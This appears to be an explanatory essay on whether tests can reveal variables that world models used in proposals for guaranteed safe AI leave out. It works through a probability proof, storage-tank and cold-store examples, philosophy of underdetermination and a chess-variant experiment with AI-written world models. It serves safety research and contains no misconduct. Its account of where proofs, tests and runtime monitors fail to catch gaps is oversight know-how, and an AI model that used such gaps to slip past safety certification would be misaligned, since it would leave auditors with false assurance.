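# Can tests reveal a variable that a model leaves out?

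## World models and the variables they leave out

In research on AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Engineers already build such models for aircraft controllers, and scientists build them for epidemics. Some researchers now want to use them to prove that an AI system is safe before it goes into service. Every model has a fixed set of variables, which always leaves out some factors in the world. Most of these omissions are harmless. For example, a model of a car's braking distance can leave out the car's colour. An omission becomes a problem when a factor that made no difference during data collection and testing starts to make one afterwards.

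Philosophers of science have worked on versions of this problem for more than a century. It now has practical importance for AI because of a proposal to base the safety of AI systems on proofs about world models.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss a serious failure. They propose adding a proof, which needs three components. The world model predicts how a given output would affect the world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate may establish that a violation never happens in the model or put an upper limit on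 the probability of one.

The specification has to use the model's terms. To prove that a robot never injures anyone, its builders need a model that includes people, injuries and the actions that lead to injuries. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between the robot's inputs and its outputs, such as motor commands.

Formally, let S be the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. A policy π is the system's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the exact probabilities. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and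 the system passes if the result falls within a permitted range. Only m represents the real world in this calculation, so two real situations that differ only in a variable S leaves out count as the same state in the proof.

A proof about a poor model is worth little, so Definition 3.1 of the proposal sets three criteria. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model. Under criterion 3, the model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of allowing too much.

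Criterion 3 does not require a complete model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. This is sensible, since no complete model exists. But someone must then judge which factors are relevant, and nobody can judge a factor they have not thought of. The verifier cannot identify the missing factor either, because it uses only what is in m.

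In reply to such doubts, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. But it makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. If the model includes the assumption that the road is dry, an auditor can read this and dispute it. Leaving out a variable also means assuming that it makes no difference, but this assumption isn't written in the model, so the auditor has to think of the variable before noticing the gap.

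### The basic terms

A cook's written rule for boiling eggs is a small world model. It connects the size of the egg, the minutes in boiling water and the firmness of the yolk. These variables, and the relations between them that the rule can express, are the model's *vocabulary*, which many authors call its "ontology". Air pressure is an *omitted variable*, a real factor that the vocabulary does not contain. It affects the eggs because lower pressure reduces the boiling point of water, from 100 °C at sea level to roughly 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 metres.

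Suppose the cook has only ever worked by the sea. The *observed conditions* are the range of circumstances under which somebody collected data or ran tests. Here they are one kitchen at sea level and the egg sizes and cooking times the cook has tried. An *inert factor* is one that makes no difference to the modelled variables within the observed conditions. Air pressure is effectively inert here because it hardly changes. A *trace* is any difference a factor makes to the distribution of the modelled variables, which is how often each combination of size, minutes and firmness occurs. Air pressure leaves no trace by the sea, but it would leave a clear one in a mountain hut, where eggs of the same size would be softer after the same number of minutes.

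A factor can also vary but have no effect until a particular circumstance occurs. Suppose a host records which dishes the guests finish, and some of the guests are allergic to peanuts. As long as no dish contains peanuts, the records will look the same as if nobody had the allergy.

Cars provide more serious examples. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated under particular weather and sensing conditions, and which must keep checking on the road whether those conditions still hold. An engineer would at least think to list fog and a weak sensor signal. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a subtler case. If a vehicle drives a million miles without needing its test driver, a low estimate of its failure rate seems justified, but the estimate may stop being accurate if other motorists drive more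 aggressively around such vehicles once they are used to them. The test could not reveal this effect because other motorists were still unfamiliar with the vehicles. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example against safety claims that rest on testing alone. It applies equally to a proof if the world model has no variable for how familiar other drivers are with the vehicle.

These definitions imply almost directly that no test within the observed conditions can detect an inert factor. They leave open how common such factors are and whether anyone could find them another way.

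### Omitted causes and omitted outcomes

An omitted variable can threaten a safety proof in two ways. It can be an *omitted cause*, which affects the modelled variables but is not itself modelled, or an *omitted outcome*, which is a harm that the specification cannot express.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an application in which a household robot does chores without harming the people in the home. Suppose its builders give the world model variables for the positions and speeds of the robot, the furniture and the residents, and write the specification as a limit on the probability of a collision. The model then omits floor polish, which has no effect while the robot stays on carpet but makes it slide further than the model predicts when it crosses a polished patch. Only then can a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and triggers a fallback when they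 disagree, detect the problem, perhaps too late to prevent a collision.

Suppose that footage from the robot's camera reaches a stranger. The residents' loss of privacy is an omitted outcome. Every position and speed still agrees with the model, the proof remains valid, and the monitor raises no alarm. No change of circumstances will reveal this harm if people check only the modelled variables.

Criterion 3 gives little protection against omitted outcomes. It covers only effects that are relevant to the specification, and the specification can refer only to what the model expresses, so a harm the model can't express counts as irrelevant. The robot's builders could meet the criterion as written and still leave out privacy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that cover more than a list of named harms. A specification might refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically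 judge an outcome, or use neural networks that have learned what a human concept applies to. This helps only as far as the model's states contain the necessary information. If no state records where the footage went, the hypothetical judges can't take that into account.

Testing a model under unusual conditions may expose a cause it leaves out, but asking the residents what they would mind is more likely to reveal an omitted outcome.

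### When an AI system writes the model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models to offer the best understanding of their own assumptions, but doubt that building by hand will be enough for an AI system that deals with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. For those cases they suggest, among other options, having large language models write the world model as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but states that they "remain challenging to construct".

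The British research agency ARIA has already put £59 million of public money into this kind of automation, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In the programme, fleets of AI agents are to model and verify critical systems, with cybersecurity as the current focus. Ammann observes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Humans will have to audit those parts, and the programme is funding tools that should help them find hidden assumptions and monitor systems at run time. It plans for a small human team to supervise a much larger number of agents, so a few people who did not write the model, and who have a great deal of it to read, will have to notice any omission.

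Some early evidence on what language models leave out comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five language models to turn written descriptions of situations into formal models with agents, states, actions and probabilities. For nine simple games, the researchers had reference models. Of 135 generated game models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly, and the usual fault was extra structure. In open-ended situations, with scarce resources or people whose interests conflict, four of the five language models reproduced only 21 to 38 per cent of the structure the researchers expected, although most of what they did include was justified. The benchmark is small, and no independent human annotators have yet confirmed what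 a good model of each situation must contain, so the percentages are rough. Still, omission was the more common fault in the open-ended situations, which most resemble the settings where building models by hand fails.

A proof does not correct for a variable that the model leaves out. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a task from plain language into a formal planning problem, which a conventional planner then solves. The plans have formal guarantees relative to the generated model, provided the model faithfully reflects the task.

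The natural way to check that condition is to compare the model's predictions with reality. Dalrymple and colleagues name high predictive accuracy as a main challenge for models that AI systems write, but Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, warns that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". An experiment by Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows how a model can pass a test of predictive accuracy and still be unreliable for planning. He had a language model write programs that simulate a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, and deliberately left out of the instructions the rule that the side with more pieces wins if the game reaches its limit of 100 moves. A program passed the test if it agreed with the true game on every move in a sample of randomly played games. Nine of 20 attempts produced a program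 that passed, and in all nine the sample happened to contain no game decided by the missing rule. When a search algorithm used these nine programs to plan its moves against an opponent with the true rules, it scored 34.5 per cent, counting draws as half, whereas an even match would give about 50.

The missing rule decides about 2.5 per cent of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. This difference carries over to AI safety because a capable planner steers towards situations that random tests seldom reach. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point when they advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

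The omission in this experiment was mild in two respects. The programs already represented the pieces and the move limit, so their vocabulary could express the missing rule. The rule was also rare rather than inert. If a rule decides a random game with probability r, a sample of N games misses it with probability (1 − r)^N. For this rule, that probability is about 36 per cent with 40 games and less than one in ten thousand with 400. An inert factor never decides a game, so r is zero and a sample of any size will miss it.

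### Underdetermination

Philosophers call such situations underdetermination, meaning that the evidence available at a given time may not be enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces the modern debate to the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and distinguishes two ideas that neither of them carefully separated. *Holist underdetermination* means that a failed prediction shows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. If the household robot stops too late, the fault may lie with the floor, the brakes or the speed sensor. *Contrastive underdetermination* means that the same evidence supports more than one theory. For example, somebody who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2 may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

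While a factor has no effect, a model that includes it and a model that omits it fit the same data, which is a case of contrastive underdetermination. Once the factor starts to have an effect, the model that omits it no longer fits the data, but holist underdetermination makes it hard to tell which assumption is wrong.

Either difficulty may be transient, lasting only until better evidence arrives, or permanent, if no possible evidence would remove it. The cook's ignorance of air pressure is transient. A week of cooking in the mountains would probably end it, and the harm would be a few undercooked eggs. For an AI system with a safety certificate, the first sign of an omitted variable could be a much more harmful failure. So it matters in practice which omitted variables each test can't detect, and for how long.

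## The logical argument that an inert factor leaves no trace

A short proof using only elementary probability shows that no test within the observed conditions can detect an inert factor. Its premises matter as much as its conclusion, because each points to a way someone might still find the factor.

### The proof

Let V stand for the modelled variables, U for the omitted variable and E for the observed conditions.

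1. Write e for a single test condition in E. It includes the settings that the tester chooses and any earlier readings that affect the next one.
2. Compare two models. The larger model contains U and gives each reading v of the modelled variables a probability P(v | e, u). The smaller model omits U and gives the reading a probability P₀(v | e).
3. U is inert if, for every e in E, P(v | e, u) is the same for every value u that occurs anywhere in E. Suppose that the smaller model is right about E, so that P₀(v | e) equals this common value.
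4. The tester runs n tests and may choose each condition in the light of the earlier readings. This produces a record h = (e₁, v₁, …, eₙ, vₙ). Write r(eₖ | earlier record) for the probability that the tester chooses condition eₖ next.
5. On the smaller model, the probability of h is the product, over all n tests, of r(eₖ | earlier record) × P₀(vₖ | eₖ).
6. On the larger model, P₀(vₖ | eₖ) gives way to an average of P(vₖ | eₖ, u) over the possible values of u, weighted by how probable each value is at that point. Every number in this average equals P₀(vₖ | eₖ), so the average does too. The tester's choices have the same probabilities as before, because they depend only on the record, which does not contain U.
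7. Both models therefore give every possible record the same probability. A test of the smaller model is a rule that rejects it after some records and accepts it after others, so it rejects the model equally often whether or not U exists.
8. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record on the larger model divided by its probability on the smaller one. It equals 1. By Bayes's theorem, the odds after the tests are the odds before them multiplied by this ratio, so the odds stay where they were.

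The weights in the average make no difference, so U may stay constant, drift, or depend on everything that happened in the earlier tests. Choosing the tests cleverly won't reveal U, and neither will using a powerful learning algorithm to search the record for patterns, because the record is equally probable under both models.

Statisticians judge a test partly by its power, which is how often it rejects a false model, and partly by its false-alarm rate, which is how often it rejects a true one. The two are equal when the omitted factor is inert. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will reject the smaller model 5 per cent of the time by chance, even when U exists.

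In practice, a factor with a very small effect can also go undetected. Suppose U raises every pressure reading by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the tester knows what the average should be without it. A one-sided test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent then has about a 14 per cent chance of detecting the effect after 3,000 runs. It needs roughly 86,000 runs to reach a 90 per cent chance.

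The proof assumes that the tester's choices depend only on the record of V. If an operator smells something odd and cancels a run, the pattern of cancelled runs may contain information about U. The proof also covers only V-data from E, such as temperature or pressure readings. A chemical analysis of a tank's contents is a different kind of data and can immediately change the odds between the two models.

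### A storage tank

Suppose engineers model a factory's liquid storage tank using temperature, flow and pressure as variables. They test the tank between 20 and 70 °C. The liquid may contain a contaminant that drives a heat-releasing reaction, but only above 80 °C. Once the reaction starts, its heat speeds it up, and the pressure may rise until the tank bursts. At the tested temperatures, contaminated liquid behaves exactly like clean liquid.

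Before the tests, an engineer puts the probability that a tank is contaminated at 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. Nothing goes wrong in any of the 3,000 test runs. But a contaminated tank was just as likely as an uncontaminated one to produce this result, so the engineer multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability is still 1 in 100.

If a contaminant caused a failure in one run in 1,000 at the tested temperatures, a contaminated tank would get through 3,000 runs without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time. Assuming an uncontaminated tank never fails, 3,000 runs without a failure should lower the engineer's estimate of the chance that the tank is contaminated from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. The same runs would be no evidence against a contaminant that has no effect at those temperatures.

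The engineer may not suspect a particular threshold. Suppose they think there is again a 1 in 100 chance of a contaminant that always reacts above some temperature, and that this temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 120 °C. Clean runs up to 70 °C rule out half of that range, so the probability of a contaminant falls to about 1 in 200. More runs below 70 °C don't lower it further. Tests can thus reduce a general worry about omitted variables by ruling out the versions that would already have shown up.

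The proof shows that the tests leave an engineer's probability of contamination unchanged. An engineer who starts at one in a million ends at one in a million, so the proof doesn't make contamination likely. The starting probability has to come from something other than the tests. Whether a preference for simple models could supply it is a separate question.

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have been observed. If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound. For the 3,000 runs here, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

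The calculation is correct, but it covers only runs under the tested conditions. Suppose the liquid is contaminated, hot weather takes the tank above 80 °C in one run out of fifty, and the tank bursts every time. The failure rate in service is then 2 per cent, twenty times the bound. Likewise, a million test miles without a failure give a bound of three failures per million miles only for traffic like that in the test.

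### What a test in the model's own terms can find

The proof rules out detecting an inert factor only by tests within E. A test outside E may still reveal the factor, even if the test is expressed entirely in the model's own vocabulary. For example, "Heat the tank to 85 °C and watch the pressure" uses only the model's terms, and this test would expose the contaminant. Whether such a test exists for a given factor depends on the conditions under which the factor has an effect.

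| Omitted factor | Example in the tank | Can more tests at 20–70 °C reveal it? | Can any test stated in temperature, flow and pressure reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active now | Sediment that slows the flow | Often | Often |
| Needs an untried setting of a modelled variable | A contaminant that reacts above 80 °C | No | Yes, by heating the tank |
| Needs a change outside the model | A residue in the lining that reacts with an additive only another supplier uses | Not before the change | Not before the change |
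| Never active | A dissolved gas that would react only at 2,000 °C | No | No |
| Omitted outcome, occurring now | Escaping vapour that harms workers' lungs | No | No |

Claims that a factor is undetectable "in principle" do not distinguish these cases. Magnus (2003) helps to separate them in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science*, which argues that a claim of underdetermination always involves a set of rival theories, a standard of responsible judgement and a scope, which is the range of circumstances in which nobody could responsibly choose between the rivals. The scope may include every logically possible circumstance, only those the laws of nature allow, only those people could bring about in practice, or just the present state of enquiry. A choice that is impossible within a wide scope is also impossible within any narrower one, but the reverse does not hold.

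The argument doesn't apply to the sediment, because the sediment isn't inert. It changes the distribution of flow readings, and a large enough sample will usually reveal the difference, although the effects of some active variables look like ordinary noise.

One hot test would settle the choice between the models for the contaminant that needs 80 °C, so that choice is open only at present, not in principle. Heating a full tank could burst it, but a chemist could heat a few grams of the liquid in a laboratory instead. A larger model is harder to test fully. With 20 modelled variables and ten settings for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about three million years. Every one of those tests can be described in the model's vocabulary, but nobody will run more than a tiny fraction of them.

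The engineers miss the contaminant because they have tested only a narrow range of temperatures, not because their model lacks a variable for it. A model that contained every relevant variable but had the wrong formula for pressure above 80 °C would pass the same 3,000 tests.

The residue in the lining is different, because here the model's vocabulary does matter. The engineers could test every combination of temperature, flow and pressure and find nothing, since every run would use the present supplier's liquid. They could easily reveal the residue by putting some of another supplier's liquid in contact with the lining. But the model's terms can't express a change of supplier, so somebody has to suspect that the supplier matters before proposing the test.

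Even so, the residue is undetectable only until the factory changes supplier, when ordinary pressure readings may reveal that something is wrong. Magnus discusses a philosophical example with the same structure. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green through today and blue from tomorrow. No past or present evidence can decide between the two, but examining an emerald tomorrow will.

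Engineers can sometimes find the evidence sooner without having thought of the residue. If they test tanks in several factories, they will probably also vary the supplier, the climate and the staff. This widens E in ways that the model cannot describe. They may then see an unexplained rise in pressure at one site, which is enough to show that the smaller model is wrong.

The strong wording is right for the dissolved gas. A steel tank melts at around 1,500 °C, so the gas will never react in it, and V-data cannot reveal the gas under any conditions that could arise there. The gas is also harmless to any specification stated in V, because the specification's score depends on how temperature, flow and pressure behave, and they behave the same with or without the gas.

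The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example of this kind from Bas van Fraassen. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation could reveal which is true. The entry suggests that a natural response is to drop the claim about absolute velocity from the theory. An engineer can likewise leave the gas out of the model, as long as the specification mentions only V.

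The harmful vapour is an omitted outcome, like the household robot's leaked camera footage. It satisfies the same equations as the gas, so the mathematics of V cannot distinguish a harmless factor from one whose harm the model omits. But the vapour is injuring people, and a vapour detector or a conversation with the workers could reveal it now. "Undetectable in principle" here means only that thermometers, flow meters and pressure gauges can't detect it.

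### Rivals that no evidence could rule out

Some philosophers have defended the much stronger claim that every scientific theory has rivals that no possible evidence could separate from it. Tulodziecki sets out the usual argument in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (2025). Its first premise is that every theory has rivals that contradict it but make the same observable predictions. Its second is that only agreement with the evidence counts in choosing between theories. If both premises are true, nobody has good grounds for believing a theory rather than its rivals.

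The inert-factor argument does not depend on either premise. The two models it compares agree within E but may disagree elsewhere. It also allows reasons other than fit with the data for preferring one model. The engineer could consider contamination much less probable than its absence both before and after the tests.

In 1996 the philosopher André Kukla defended the first premise with a method that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, produces rivals to any theory T. One rival is that everything T implies about observable things is true, but T itself is false. Another is that the world follows T when somebody observes it and a specific other theory when nobody does. A third is that powerful beings manipulate our experience to make T appear true.

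P. Kyle Stanford, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that such recipes replace underdetermination with "familiar philosophical chestnuts". He compares Kukla's rivals to the demon that Descartes imagined as the source of all his experiences. The demon casts as much doubt on the kettle in the kitchen as on electrons, so it poses no special problem for science. The objection carries over to safety, because a doubt that applies equally to every bridge, aircraft and storage tank is no reason to distrust one certificate more than another.

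### Earman's case for a distinct problem

Earman (1993), in *Underdetermination, Realism, and Reason*, had already argued that underdetermination involves more than general scepticism. He was answering Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, who thought philosophers had greatly overstated the importance of rival theories with the same observable consequences. According to the encyclopedia, Earman replied that nobody can say how serious the problem is without specifying a method of learning from evidence. He chose Bayesian methods, and argued that their long-run reliability is in doubt for hypotheses stated in a richer language than the evidence.

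*Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability* (Douven and Horsten, 1998) sets out the logic in detail. Earman divides the terms of a language into observational terms and the rest, and sentences that report evidence may use only the observational ones. An omitted variable U is like a non-observational term, since data on the included variables V cannot contain it. Earman distinguishes three ways in which hypotheses can be hard to tell apart, two of which Douven and Horsten discuss. In the first, the hypotheses have the same consequences among the evidence sentences. In the second, two possible worlds agree on every evidence sentence, but one hypothesis is true in the first world and the other in the second.

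If two possible worlds produce the same evidence but a different hypothesis is true in each, no method can reliably choose between the hypotheses. A reliable method would have to settle eventually on the true hypothesis in every possible world. But because the evidence is the same in both worlds, any method gives the same answers in both, and those answers are wrong in one of them. Earman's theorem states that such a pair of worlds always exists for hypotheses that go beyond the observational terms and have the same observational consequences, if the evidence may include any sentence in observational terms.

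Claims about observable things can avoid this problem. In an everyday version of Earman's example, the claim is that everybody on an endless list of people has a friend on the list. Neither the claim nor its denial implies anything about whether two particular people are friends. Yet any list for which the claim is true differs from any list for which it is false in whether at least one particular pair are friends. Earman concludes that doubt about unobservable things does not automatically extend to observable ones.

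Douven and Horsten criticise this comparison because its two halves use different standards of evidence. The theorem allows very complicated general statements to count as evidence, whereas the example allows only combinations of particular facts. Anyone who observes that Ann is a friend of Bob has also observed that Ann has a friend. If statements like "Ann has a friend" count as evidence, the claim that everybody has a friend implies one of them, and the example no longer works. Douven and Horsten then apply a single standard to both kinds of hypothesis and still find a difference between them, so they support Earman's conclusion on better grounds.

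Their criticism applies directly to the tank example. If pressure readings at 85 °C count as possible evidence, the models with and without the contaminant make different predictions, and one reading may be enough to choose between them. If only readings between 20 and 70 °C count, a world with the contaminant can produce the same evidence as a world without it, so no method that relies on those readings can reliably tell the two apart. For the dissolved gas and the harmful vapour, the two worlds produce the same evidence even if readings at every attainable temperature count.

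Earman also looked for cases in real science. General relativity permits universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart, because light from the regions that would settle the question would never arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* report that John Manchak later strengthened this example, so that the choice stays open even if the observer may assume that the physical laws found locally hold everywhere. Earman's other example is a pair of theories, one describing Newtonian gravity as a force and the other as curved spacetime. The notes present this example as less convincing, since John Norton has argued that the two may be one theory in different notations.

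Earman thought a few concrete cases were enough to suspect that there are many more, which people miss only for lack of imagination. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of science disagree, because the convincing cases all come from highly mathematical physics. That seems a fair reason to doubt that most theories have perfect rivals. But it does little to weaken the inert-factor argument, which requires only a rival that agrees within E, such as the one a contaminated tank provides.

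### Whether the argument is only general scepticism

The contaminated tank resembles one of Kukla's rivals, which claims that the world follows T whenever somebody observes it. Replacing "whenever somebody observes it" with "between 20 and 70 °C" gives the larger model. Heating the tank above 70 °C would test for the contaminant, but no test could refute Kukla's version, because any test would involve observing the world, and under observation the rival makes the same predictions as T.

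Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls theories *empirically equivalent* if they share all their consequences in purely observational terms, and *data equivalent* if they merely fit the data in hand. The models with and without the contaminant are data equivalent but not empirically equivalent, so new data could still favour one of them. Full empirical equivalence would rule that out, as *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter in a book on ethics, points out. Stanford's complaint, as he directed it against Kukla, therefore doesn't apply to the inert-factor argument. Stanford also holds that rivals which merely fit the existing evidence are enough for a serious problem, provided that they keep turning up, and he appeals to the history of science to show that they do.

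A similar complaint is harder to avoid, because people can produce data-equivalent rivals as mechanically as Kukla produced his. The encyclopedia's notes adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which all the evidence that doughnuts are delicious fits equally well with the hypothesis that they are delicious if made and eaten before 2028 and inedible afterwards. Somebody could likewise object to any certificate by supposing that an unnamed factor will cause a disaster just outside the tested range. Unlike Descartes's demon, this rival makes a testable prediction. But it applies equally to every tank, and if the engineers test up to 90 °C, the objector can move the disaster to 91 °C.

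Worrall accepts that data-equivalent rivals are always available, but denies that they are therefore equally well supported. The proof is compatible with this, because it shows only that V-data from E do not favour either model. One model may still have much better support from other evidence. According to the encyclopedia, Laudan and Leplin describe how this can happen even when two theories have the same observable consequences. One of the theories may follow from a more general theory that has independent support. For example, if chemists have seen the same contaminant react in other tanks, the engineer has a reason to take it seriously, and no run below 70 °C could provide or remove that reason.

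A rival explanation can therefore fit the evidence without being a serious competitor. Tulodziecki's example is a sufficiently elaborate story about a faked moon landing, which is also compatible with the existing evidence. *Underdetermination in Science* describes a more serious case from research on primates. Hungry chimpanzees begged from a trainer who was facing them rather than from one who had turned away. They may have understood that the trainer had to see them, or they may have learned from experience that trainers who face them are more likely to hand over food. Both explanations come from what researchers already know about animals. Testing the chimpanzees in a situation where past experience gave them no guidance might distinguish the two explanations.

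The philosopher Philip Kitcher asks doubters to produce a rival explanation before anyone considers whether it threatens a theory. This rule is reasonable for deciding what to believe, but it suits safety certificates less well, because a contaminant that nobody has named can still burst a tank. Dropping the rule altogether, though, would let an objector who keeps moving the predicted disaster reject every certificate, including those for safe tanks.

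The inert-factor argument goes beyond general scepticism when there is a specific reason to expect a difference outside E. The reason might be a known reaction, a planned change of supplier or a summer hotter than any during the tests. It need not identify the omitted variable. An engineer who knows that the factory will change supplier next year has grounds to doubt the 0.1 per cent bound for next year's liquid, even without knowing about the residue in the lining.

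## Why a visible discrepancy need not reveal the missing variable

Holist underdetermination is the problem that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. A wholly inert factor never makes a prediction fail, so this problem adds nothing to the argument about inert factors. It becomes important when an omitted variable has a slight effect, because people can mistake that effect for noise, a faulty sensor or a badly fitted parameter.

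Suppose engineers model a cold store for vaccines. They assume that heat leaks in at 100 watts for every degree of difference between the outside and inside air, and they leave out sunlight on the roof. On cloudy spring days, when the difference is 20 degrees, the cooler has to remove 2,200 watts instead of the predicted 2,000. Engineers call the gap between a measured and a predicted value a *residual*.

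If they suspect the insulation, they can raise the leak in the model to 110 watts per degree, and the residual disappears. On a clear summer day with a temperature difference of 30 degrees, the adjusted model predicts a load of 3,300 watts, within the cooler's limit of 3,500. But the sun now adds 800 watts rather than 200, so the real load is 3,800 watts and the vaccines get too warm.

The engineers could have discovered the mistake in spring. When the temperature difference is only 10 degrees, a leak of 110 watts per degree implies a load of 1,100 watts, but the real load under the same clouds would be 1,200. They could also have checked for noise by averaging many readings, and for a meter that reads 10 per cent too high by comparing it with a good one. But changing one number is easy and makes the model fit, so they may not look any further.

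### Duhem and Foucault's light experiment

Duhem argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, they also need *auxiliary assumptions*, or background assumptions about things like the instruments and the surroundings. A failed prediction therefore counts only against the hypothesis and these assumptions taken together.

His best-known example concerns the nature of light. One theory held that light is a stream of very fast particles, and another that it is a wave in some medium. Newton and his followers explained why light bends when it enters water by supposing that the water attracts the particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite. The French physicist Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels faster in air. His colleague François Arago seems to have thought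 that this conclusively refuted the particle theory.

Duhem disagreed, because the failed prediction depended on both the particle hypothesis and assumptions about how air and water act on the particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble. He also pointed out that refuting the particle theory would not have proved the wave theory, since light might be neither particles nor waves.

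### Quine's web of belief

Duhem thought his argument applied only to theoretical physics, but Quine extended it to all knowledge. He compared a person's beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges, so that a surprising experience requires a change somewhere in the web but does not determine where.

In Quine's example, somebody believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, goes there and sees none. They could give up the belief, or they could conclude that they are on the wrong street, mistaken about what brick looks like, or hallucinating. Quine held that people could keep any belief "come what may" if they were willing to change enough of their others, even the laws of logic.

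He thought some of these changes were more sensible than others, and that people prefer to make as few as possible and to change the beliefs that matter least to the rest of the web. This preference usually serves engineers well, because a faulty thermometer is more likely than an error in the laws of heat conduction. But it also makes an omitted variable easier to miss. Replacing a sensor is a small change, while adding a variable to a verified model means writing a new model and repeating the proof, so the people responsible have a strong reason to try the sensor first.

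### Neptune and Vulcan

In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit Newton's mechanics predicted. They kept Newton's laws and questioned the auxiliary assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to produce the discrepancy, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

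Mercury presented a similar problem. The point of its orbit closest to the sun slowly shifts, and the pull of the known planets left about 43 seconds of arc per century (just over a hundredth of a degree) of that shift unexplained. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the sun, and named it Vulcan, but no such planet exists. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy without adding a planet.

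Astronomers had no obvious sign that the discrepancies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury needed different treatment. Neptune's discovery even gave them good reason to propose another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. Duhem had hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to abandon a hypothesis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the Vulcan case as evidence that good sense offers little help.

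Neptune was an omitted variable of a kind that Newton's mechanics could already represent, a planet with a mass and a position, so astronomers only had to add one more. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new relation between matter, space and motion, which Newton's mechanics did not contain. Adding more objects of the kind a model already represents won't supply a missing relation.

Both proposals were easier to check than a vague appeal to instrument error because they implied that a planet should be in a particular region of the sky, where astronomers could look for it with a telescope. If an engineer blames "a sensor glitch" without naming the sensor or the fault, colleagues have nothing so specific to look for.

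### Dividing the blame with Bayes's theorem

Bayesian methods can be used to assign blame more exactly. Suppose that, before seeing the cold-store readings, the engineers assign a probability of 0.9 that the model is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that noticeably affects the load, and 0.6 that the sensors are sound. They treat the two questions as independent. The meter then shows 200 watts more than the model predicts.

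This discrepancy is impossible if the model is complete and the sensors are sound. An unsound sensor could be wrong by many different amounts, so the engineers give this particular discrepancy a probability of 0.05 if the sensors are unsound, whether or not the model is complete. If the model is incomplete but the sensors are sound, they put the probability at 0.001. They estimate that about one in fifty of the things they might have left out would raise the load noticeably, and that a noticeable rise would have a one in twenty chance of being about this large.

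| Model complete? | Sensors sound? | Probability before | Probability of the discrepancy | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| No | No | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.02006, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The engineers' belief in the model falls only from 0.9 to about 0.897, while their belief in the sensors falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. Their arithmetic is correct, but it leaves them almost certain that the sensors are faulty. In fact the sensors are sound and the model leaves out sunlight. This is the case in the bottom row, to which the engineers now give a probability of 0.3 per cent.

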